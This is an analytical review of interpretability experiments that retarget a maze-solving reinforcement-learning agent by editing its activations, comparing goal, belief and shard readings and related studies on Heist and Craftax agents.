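Betley's results suggest how a retargeting edit could fail. The seven convolutions after the clamp must turn the clamped activation into a direction, which channels like 121 and 73 then pass to the final layers. If these channels respond to a clamp as they do to real cheese, they should often indicate the correct direction when the clamp is near the top-right corner and the direction to the corner when the clamp is far from it. In the second case, the mouse would walk competently to the corner, as it usually does when an edit fails.

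This would also explain why the mouse has trouble reaching the same targets whether real cheese or a clamp marks them. The mouse often ignores real cheese far from the corner, so the problem probably lies in the layers that both signals pass through, and not just in the team's crude clamp.

This remains conjecture for edited agents. Betley tested real cheese and didn't retarget the mouse, while Mini and colleagues retargeted it but didn't report what happened in the last convolutional layer. Nobody has shown that channel 121 or 73 points to the corner when a clamp fails. Betley also found the two channels' data so similar that it looked like a mistake, even after three checks, so the channels can't explain why Turner thought the bottom right was harder to reach than the top left.

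It is also unclear whether the clamp is too weak or the corner's pull too strong. A distant target might need a higher clamp value than a near one. Researchers could raise the clamp for distant targets only and see whether the mouse starts to reach them before its behaviour breaks down. They could also keep the clamp unchanged and set channel 121 to zero when the target is in the bottom right. If the mouse then reached the target more often, the corner's pull would be at least part of the problem.

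## Whether the edited signal is a goal or a belief about the cheese

When a clamp in channel 55 sends the mouse to an empty square, it may have changed where the mouse is trying to go, or it may have made the network represent cheese at that square without changing the mouse's goal of reaching cheese. The mouse walks to the same square in both cases. The difference matters because researchers who hope to redirect AI systems mostly want to give them new goals rather than feed them false information that suits their old ones.

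In their October 2023 paper, Mini and colleagues write that they pinpointed internal goal representations in a trained policy network, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. In their March write-up, they more modestly described the channels as inputs to goal-oriented circuits, which the channels affect "basically by passing messages about where the cheese is". That sounds more like a belief, in the thin sense of an internal record that changes with the facts.

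### Three readings

On the *belief reading*, the eleven channels record where the cheese is, and later layers determine whether the network goes there. On the *goal reading*, the channels record where to go, so the destination is already set by this layer. The team favours a *shard reading*, in which the channels feed several separate attractions to cheese. Each attraction varies in strength with the situation and competes with other influences, such as the attraction to the corner.

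| Edit | Belief reading | Goal reading | Shard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an empty square | Mouse goes there if it would go to real cheese there | Mouse goes there even if it would ignore real cheese there | Mouse goes there if the new attraction outweighs the others |
| Remove the cheese's effect | Mouse acts as if there were no cheese | Mouse loses the cheese as a destination | Other attractions take over |
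| Strengthen the cheese's effect | Little change if the network already detects the cheese | Little change if the mouse was already going there | Stronger attraction to the cheese |

The retargeting results already count somewhat against the goal reading. The edited mouse often ignores marked squares far from the top-right corner, just as the unedited mouse often ignores real cheese there. If the clamp wrote in a destination that the network had already settled on, the mouse shouldn't be so choosy. (A clamp that is too weak could produce the same failures, though.)

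The channels also track the cheese as it moves around the maze, and the mouse ignores the cheese in many mazes. If the channels encoded a goal, their signal at the cheese should be missing or weaker in those mazes. Nobody has reported comparing them with mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese, but it would be easy to record channel 55's value at the cheese in mazes with similar cheese positions and check whether it is lower when the mouse goes elsewhere.

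### The cheese vector

The team's most detailed evidence comes from the cheese vector, the first edit they tried, before they had found the cheese-tracking channels. They calculate it separately for each maze:

1. Put the mouse at the start, run the network on the maze with its cheese, and save all 32,768 activations at the layer.
2. Remove the cheese, leave the mouse at the start, and run the network again.
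3. Subtract the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese.

The team then puts the cheese back and subtracts this vector in every forward pass as the mouse moves through the maze.

The March write-up illustrates this with an imaginary layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). If the activations are (0, 0) when the mouse is somewhere else in the maze, the edit subtracts the vector to give (−1, −1), and the network continues its computation with those values.

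At the decision squares of the mazes from seeds 0 to 99, subtracting the vector usually stopped the mouse from turning towards the cheese. Most of the lost probability went to the move towards the corner, and the probability of other moves hardly changed. The probability of going to the cheese increased noticeably only in seed 16, by only 0.005.

### Is subtraction the same as removing the cheese?

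The edit is trivial when the mouse is at the start, because subtracting the difference that cheese makes leaves exactly the activations the network would have had without cheese. The team responds that they calculate the vector with the mouse at the start but subtract it wherever the mouse goes, and at other positions the subtraction needn't produce the no-cheese activations.

We can write down what is left over. Let A(c, s) be the activations with cheese at c and the mouse at s, let A(∅, s) be the activations without cheese, and let s₀ be the start. The effect of the cheese when the mouse is at s is

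D(s) = A(c, s) − A(∅, s)

The cheese vector is D(s₀), so the edited activations are

A(c, s) − D(s₀) = A(∅, s) + [D(s) − D(s₀)]

The term in brackets is the error. If the cheese has the same effect on this layer wherever the mouse is, the error is zero and the edit removes that effect exactly.

The error must often be small, because each activation in this layer depends on only part of the image. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect a block of about 10×10 activations, and so can the mouse. If the two are more than roughly 16 maze squares apart, horizontally or vertically, no activation can respond to both. The error is therefore exactly zero when the mouse's starting square and its present square are both that far from the cheese. Only large mazes allow such distances, but even when the mouse and cheese are closer, they may share only a few activations at the edges of their blocks.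 The team is right that the edit isn't trivial everywhere, but it is closer to trivial than their answer suggests.

The edited mouse usually behaves as if there were no cheese. Mini and colleagues compared arrow maps for a maze with the cheese removed and the same maze with the cheese present but the cheese vector subtracted. In seeds 0 and 12, the maps were essentially identical. In seed 7 they differed, and the team concluded that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

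Seed 7 is a 5×5 maze, so the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese in any direction. The cheese's effect is most likely to depend on the mouse's position when the two are this close, so the mismatch is about where we'd expect it. Comparing the error across maze sizes would show whether this closeness explains the mismatch.

The match in seeds 0 and 12 doesn't prove the belief reading, even though the mouse acts as if it can't see the cheese. If the error is small, the edited activations are nearly the same as those in a maze without cheese, so the later layers will respond in nearly the same way whatever the activations mean. A goal signal meaning "go here" would also disappear if the cheese were removed.

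### Moving the vector to another maze

A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place in both, to within about two squares. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. It had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is in a different part of the image. The team had first thought of the vector as a kind of general motivation to get cheese, but in that case it should have worked in any maze.

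This shows that the vector works locally, but the architecture made that almost certain. Cheese can't affect most of the grid at this layer, so the layer has nowhere to store a general motivation that is the same all over the maze. Sliding seed 0's vector across the grid until it lined up with the cheese in seed 3 would test the idea better. If it then worked, the same pattern would work for cheese anywhere, and the original transfer would have failed because the vector was misaligned.

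Turner saw that this locality might matter in other games. In an earlier study of CoinRun, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues made small edits that blinded an agent to particular objects, including buzzsaws. Turner was at first 70% confident that simple vectors would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He lowered this to 40% after realising that buzzsaws move around the image, then raised it to 60% because of other results.

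The successful transfer to seed 795 is more helpful for choosing between the readings. Whether the unedited mouse goes to the cheese depends partly on the length of the walk, which depends on the walls. If the network had already decided by this layer whether to go, the cheese's effect on this layer should also depend on the walls, and a vector from a maze with different walls should work poorly. The vector still worked, which suggests that the network decides later and favours the belief reading over the goal reading. Swapping the eleven channels between mazes also supports the belief reading, though not perfectly. Neither result rules out a signal that means something like "cheese here, worth going to if it's close".

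### Why adding the vector does little

Grietzer's explanation for why adding the cheese vector does little is that the network has already detected the cheese.

Another possible reason is that the mouse has little room to improve, since its median probability of turning towards the cheese was already 0.81. But adding the vector also didn't help much in mazes where the mouse mostly ignores the cheese and the probability could rise a lot. In those mazes, the cheese signal is probably strong enough already, and something later in the network stops the mouse from going to the cheese.

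That fits the belief reading well. It's harder to reconcile with a simple version of the shard reading, in which a stronger signal means a stronger attraction, unless the attraction levels off at normal signal strength. The team also tried other multiples of the vector and found no appreciable difference.

With the clamp, however, a stronger signal did work better, and the team settled on about nine times the normal value in channel 55. Perhaps a single clamped activation resembles cheese so poorly that the network needs a high value to detect it, whereas the cheese vector strengthens a complete pattern that the network already detects. Gradually increasing the full pattern for cheese at an empty square would test this. If the mouse's behaviour changed sharply as the pattern reached its normal strength and then levelled off, that would look like detection, but if the effect kept growing steadily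 well past that point, it would look more like attraction.

The levelling-off may also be peculiar to this network, since adding the vector did strengthen cheese-seeking in the other network that Turner tried.

### The argument under the March 2023 post

A reader of the write-up by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader thought a belief was at least as likely, because moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of where the cheese is.

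Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is counts as part of changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a nearby region of the maze, which depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He argued that motivation has to be built from parts that aren't themselves motivations, and that it will feel strange the first few times we look at one of those parts and find that it only represents where something is.

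That seems right, but the definition is very broad. The first layers of the network, which pick out a few yellowish pixels, are also part of the computation that draws the mouse to cheese. If they count as motivation too, we learn little about what channel 55 does by calling it motivational.

The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simple operations and that editing the belief redirects this mouse, but doubted the method would scale. Suppose we want a capable planner to put the red balls in the blue basket. We could try to find a false belief that makes it do so, but which belief would work depends on everything else the planner believes and on its plans. As planners get smarter, there may be no reliable way to find a belief that would produce a given type of behaviour. The reader thought some other part of the agent might allow that kind of control, and would reserve the word "values"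 for it.

The maze agent is unusually easy to steer with a false signal because it has no memory. When it reaches the marked square and finds no cheese, it keeps no record of this, and the clamp supplies the same false signal at the next step. An agent with a memory could register that the cheese was missing and start to discount the signal. A false belief about the cheese would also fail to steer an agent that didn't seek cheese.

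Turner largely conceded that retargeting an advanced system's search in this way wouldn't be very practical. He was more interested in understanding how training builds motivations, so that researchers could design training to produce the ones they want, and in new tools for interpreting and steering networks.

Grietzer defended the word "motivation" on different grounds. He pointed out that several channels encode the cheese's location but seem to set off cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each channel as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-seeking computation. A single belief used by the whole network wouldn't need to be split up like that. However, redundant copies of one belief could also differ slightly, so the argument depends on showing that the channels do separate jobs.

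### Would it work at any layer?

Another reader expected subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. Subtracting the cheese from the input image erases it, and subtraction should have the same effect in later layers as long as the network is still mainly decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stops working should therefore be where the agent starts to plan its moves.

The vector must stop working at some layer. If the cheese makes "up" more likely when the mouse is at the start, a vector calculated from the network's outputs at that square would make "up" less likely on every square, including those where the cheese is to the left. Mini and colleagues report results for only one layer, so we don't know where the vector stops working.

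Finding it would be useful, but it might not mark the start of planning. Suppose a network first works out the direction to the cheese from every square, and only then looks up the direction for the mouse's square. The finished map of directions would be the same wherever the mouse was, so subtracting a vector calculated at the start would remove the cheese's contribution cleanly, even though the network had already done all the planning. The subtraction could also fail before any planning, if the mouse and cheese were so close that the network's response to one altered its response to the other.

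*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found that some channels in the last convolutional layer already favour particular moves. Somewhere between the cheese-location channels and that layer, the network turns the cheese's location into a next move, and it may do so without ever representing a destination as such.

### The case for shards

*Shard theory* holds that reinforcement learning tends to give an agent several influences on its decisions, each triggered by certain situations, rather than one fixed objective. It calls these influences shards, and the smaller circuits that make them up subshards. One reader couldn't see what the maze results had to do with the theory, other than that the team called itself Team Shard. Turner answered with a list of claims that he took the theory to make:

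- Agents have multiple goals, and the context determines which are active.
- Past rewards help to predict which goals a situation will activate. For example, cheese near the top-right corner resembles the cheese that earned reward in training.
- Each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can influence separately, as the different effects of channels 42 and 55 suggest.

In a later comment, Turner argued that the n = 5 agent doesn't fit the usual account of goal misgeneralization, in which several goals would earn full reward in training and the agent learns the wrong one. That account fits the n = 1 agent, but for n = 5, "go to the top-right region" doesn't earn full reward, because the mouse still has to find the cheese there. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, not all of which maximise reward by themselves. He thought this refuted extremely confident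 versions of the claim that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximise reward in training.

A reader questioned whether anyone held the view being criticised, that a network's built-in bias towards some solutions only matters for choosing between policies that earn equal reward. The reader said that if this view were right, training would nearly always produce a network that memorised its training data, which nobody seems to predict.

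A single goal could explain much of the behaviour, though it does look like the result of more than one influence. A mouse might want only cheese but have learned to expect it in the top right, and so give little weight to signs of cheese elsewhere. It would take cheese near the corner, often ignore cheese far away, and head for the top right when it saw none. The cheese vector provides some evidence against this explanation, because strengthening the signs of distant cheese should make such a mouse go to it, and mostly didn't. Mice that settle neither at the cheese nor in the top right are also hard to explain with a single goal.

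Mini and colleagues also found that they could subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn to the top right, as we'd expect if the cheese and the corner influenced it separately. This is a weak test, though, because both edits push the mouse in much the same direction. Strengthening the corner's pull while marking a square on the other side of the maze would show more about how the influences compete.

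The most convincing evidence that the channels do different jobs would be finding some mazes where disabling channel 42 weakens cheese-seeking but disabling channel 88 doesn't, and others where the reverse is true. The evidence so far comes mainly from channel 42, since clamping channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping channel 55.

### An agent that seeks or avoids cheese on cue

It is hard to tell whether the edited signal is a belief about where the cheese is or a goal of going there, because training always rewarded this agent for reaching the cheese. The belief and the goal called for the same moves, so training did not push the network to represent them separately. To distinguish the two, researchers would need an agent for which the same cheese is sometimes a target and sometimes not.

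Researchers could train the same kind of network on mazes that contain both cheese and a star, placed anywhere, with neither on the way to the other. In mazes with blue walls, the cheese would earn +10 and the star −10. In mazes with red walls, the rewards would be reversed. Touching either object would end the episode. The colour has to cover the whole maze because each activation in the layer under study depends only on a nearby part of the maze. If the cue were a coloured patch in one corner, it couldn't yet affect activations around distant cheese, and the channels would look like beliefs for that reason alone.

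Once the agent reliably chose the right object, the researchers would look for channels that track the cheese in blue mazes. They would then clamp those channels at an empty square in a side branch, using the same walls and clamp in both colours of maze.

If the channels encode a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse should go to the marked square when the walls are blue but still go to the star when they are red. If they encode a destination, it should go to the marked square in both cases. The blue mazes also test whether the clamp is strong enough. If it works there, weakness alone can't explain a failure in red mazes. The channels' unedited activity would also help distinguish the two explanations, since activity that encodes a belief about the cheese should keep tracking the cheese when the walls turn red, while activity that encodes a destination should switch to the star's location.

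To test whether the mouse actively avoids imaginary cheese, the researchers would have to open an extra wall so that two routes led to the star. If the walls were red and the clamp were on the shorter route, a mouse that mistook the clamp for cheese should take the longer one.

The result might not fit either reading cleanly. Some channels could track the cheese's location only when the cheese is worth having, and others only when it is dangerous. Clamping the first set would then attract the mouse in blue mazes, and clamping the second would repel it in red ones, which would be closer to the shard reading. Training an agent on both cues might itself create a separation between belief and goal that the original agent never had.

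The Heist agent in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* offers a partial version of this experiment, because its target changes within a single level.

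## Whether similar edits redirect other trained agents

Mini and colleagues retargeted only the n = 5 agent. The easiest way to check whether the edits work more widely is to try them on the fourteen other agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in smaller or larger regions.

### The fourteen sibling networks

Turner tried the cheese vector, the difference that cheese makes to the activations, on all fourteen networks. He had avoided looking at results from these networks so that he could test his forecasts, and he gave an 80% probability that the method would visibly work on at least seven. The method counted as working if subtracting the vector left far fewer arrows pointing to the cheese in mazes where the agent normally went there.

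Subtracting the vector worked on thirteen agents, though one of those results was ambiguous because the agent (probably n = 2) rarely goes to the cheese anyway. The exception was the n = 1 agent, which never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. Turner judged the results from arrow maps and gave no success rates.

The result also suggests that the effect isn't specific to the n = 5 network. That was a risk because the team had chosen the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer of that network and keeping the one that seemed interesting. The same layer worked in the sibling networks too.

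However, unlike the clamp, which creates a target, the cheese vector only removes one. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the clamp on any of the siblings, or an independent repeat on the n = 5 network. Later posts that link to the March 2023 write-up by Mini and colleagues run to April 2026, and none of their titles suggests a repeat of either kind.

Repeating the clamp on a new network would take more work than repeating the subtraction. A researcher can recompute the cheese vector without knowing which channels matter. To repeat the clamp, they would have to find the cheese-tracking channels again, because channel numbering is arbitrary and channel 55 of a separately trained network may have nothing to do with cheese. They would also have to choose a new strength for the edit.

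The n = 15 agent would be the most interesting one to try because it found cheese across a much larger region in training. If the clamp fails far from the corner because the n = 5 agent never found cheese there, the clamp should work farther out in the n = 15 agent. If it doesn't, something else must limit the clamp's range.

The main later study of these maze agents, by Trim and Grayston in 2024, instead looked at which parts of the picture influenced the agent's moves and what individual channels responded to. In one convolutional layer, they found channels that were active around the mouse, but none that was active only at the cheese. That layer probably comes before the one Mini and colleagues edited, so both findings can be right.

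### An agent with several targets

The most informative comparison comes from a University of Cape Town master's thesis, supervised by Jonathan Shock, on an agent that plays the Procgen game Heist. In the hardest levels, the agent must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, and open a lock with each before it can reach a gem. The same object is therefore the target at one stage and not at another, which never happens with the cheese.

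The author trained a network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, for about 800 million steps. It mastered the game, but only with an unlimited supply of levels. Most of the results come from a single saved copy of this network.

The author recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze to see how the network distinguishes its targets. At each step, the network processed four versions of the picture, with a blue, green or red key or the gem at the end of the arm. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. The averages for different objects rose and fell together over the walk, with correlations of about 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another.

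The author concluded that the level of activation, rather than the choice of channel, indicates the current target. The T-maze alone can't establish this, because each picture contained only one object and the level could simply indicate what that object was. The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because the four pictures differed only in that object.

A test with all four objects present provides better evidence. The author put one in each arm of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The author then added a single number, or *offset*, to every activation in a layer:

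| Layer | Offset | Object | How often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| An earlier convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| The same earlier layer | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

A plausible explanation for the switch from blue to green is that adding a positive number makes the layer's activations resemble those from later in the game, when the green key comes next. Many activations start an episode strongly negative and rise as the agent collects objects. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

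By the same reasoning, a larger positive offset should send the agent to the red key and then the gem. But in the last convolutional layer, sending the agent to the red key required a *negative* offset, and the agent took the gem at most 3% of the time. The author is unsure why the negative offset works, and says it is hard to predict which value will lead to which object. The first layer was the best for sending the agent to the gem, with an offset there working 50% of the time.

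Unlike the clamp, an offset also can't specify a location, because it is the same everywhere in the maze. It can change which of the available objects the agent prefers, but it can't target an empty square. The author also tried steering the agent towards or away from particular objects with vectors, as the maze team had done, and found this far less effective than the offset. The cheese vector's success across the sibling networks therefore doesn't mean the method will work well in a different game.

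### Erasing parts of the maze

One edit to the Heist agent does depend on location. Negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze made the agent go to the remaining arm in 100% of the tests, although the walls stayed the same and it could still walk anywhere.

When the author shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever objects they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out every time. Leaving out just one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%, depending on the channel.

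This success rate is much higher than any reported for the maze clamp, but the task was easier. The cross maze has one main junction, so the agent needed to make only one correct choice, whereas the mouse may have to pass several junctions. The remaining arm also contained a real object, so in this respect the edit is more like subtracting the cheese vector than like the clamp.

The Heist network seems to identify its target before it works out the route. The author trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations. Probes on the convolutional layers after the first identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy. Accuracy for the direction of movement peaked later, at 67% in the second fully connected layer. The two stages overlap, though, since a probe on one of the convolutional layers already predicted direction with 64% accuracy. Such a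 network can also represent the route directly, as in the Sokoban player of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where channels store the planned moves.

### Values outside the normal range

Clamping one activation can steer an agent in at least one other game, as another experiment in the Heist thesis shows. This experiment is the closest to a repeat of the maze clamp. The author built a forked maze with an object at the end of each arm, then set one channel to a chosen value at a single location. Suitable values redirected the agent, and different ranges of values in the same channel worked for different objects.

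But most of the successful clamps needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, meaning higher than all but one in a thousand of the values the network produces by itself. The author therefore treats them as evidence about what the network's weights *can* do, and relies more on the zeroing experiment, since zero is a normal value. (Zeroing may still create an unusual combination. In ordinary play, a region's activations rise towards zero after the agent has collected the object there, whereas in the experiment the object was still in the picture.)

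The author repeated the clamps using *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to re-express a layer's activations with more units, in the hope that each unit will have a single meaning. These autoencoders had four times as many units as the layer had channels. Individual units still redirected the agent towards several different objects, so the sharing probably doesn't occur only because the layer has too few channels for four targets. However, the autoencoders reproduced the original activations almost perfectly, perhaps partly by copying the channels instead of separating what was mixed in them.

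The +5.5 clamp in the maze agent almost certainly has the same problem. Mini and colleagues don't give percentiles for channel 55, but it normally peaks at about 0.6. The channel has 256 activations per forward pass, so only about one activation in every four passes can exceed the 99.9th percentile. If each pass with cheese peaks near 0.6, that percentile is probably not much higher than 0.6, and 5.5 would be far beyond it.

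The +1.0 used when editing all eleven channels is harder to judge. It is still above the usual peak in channel 55, but nobody has published the normal ranges of the other ten. This milder edit scored higher than the +5.5 clamp, which is somewhat reassuring. If retargeting worked only because one activation was extreme, a smaller value in more channels should have worked worse.

The Heist author also cautions that the offsets, though reliable, may work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Raising their success rate from 94% to 100% would make them better for steering, but it wouldn't show which pathway they use.

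Plotting the retargeting score against the clamp's strength would show whether the maze agent starts to respond at normal activation values or only at values far above them.

Choosing edit strengths and controls more carefully would also help. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) studies a simpler problem, steering a trained agent between two routes to the same goal in a small gridworld. It selects the strength of each edit on validation data and uses random activation changes as a baseline, neither of which the maze team did when they measured the clamp.

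### A larger agent that did not respond

Editing activations failed altogether in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. Its agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps, and it uses stored past observations as well as the current one.

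The researcher trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would craft or which square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observations did just as well. The researcher took this to mean that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its goals. Editing the activations along the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue different goals.

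The comparison with raw observations is weak evidence, because the cheese-tracking channels would probably fail it too. The cheese is visible in the picture, so a probe could locate it there as easily as in channel 55, yet editing channel 55 steers the mouse. The failed edits are stronger evidence, though they show only that these particular directions didn't work. A probe can find a direction that predicts the agent's behaviour but that later layers don't use.

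Changing the weights was more successful. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with new rewards, for example only for killing cows or making torches, then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy at the new task. Transplanting the weights for two tasks at once usually made the agent pursue both.

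The researcher thinks these weights strengthen reflexes for particular tasks and don't redirect any general ability to plan. The original training had already rewarded the agent's first completion of most of the tasks, and the others were useful for getting around. It is unclear whether the method could give the agent an arbitrary new goal. Each transplant also requires first training a copy of the agent on the new task, whereas moving the maze clamp to another square requires no training.
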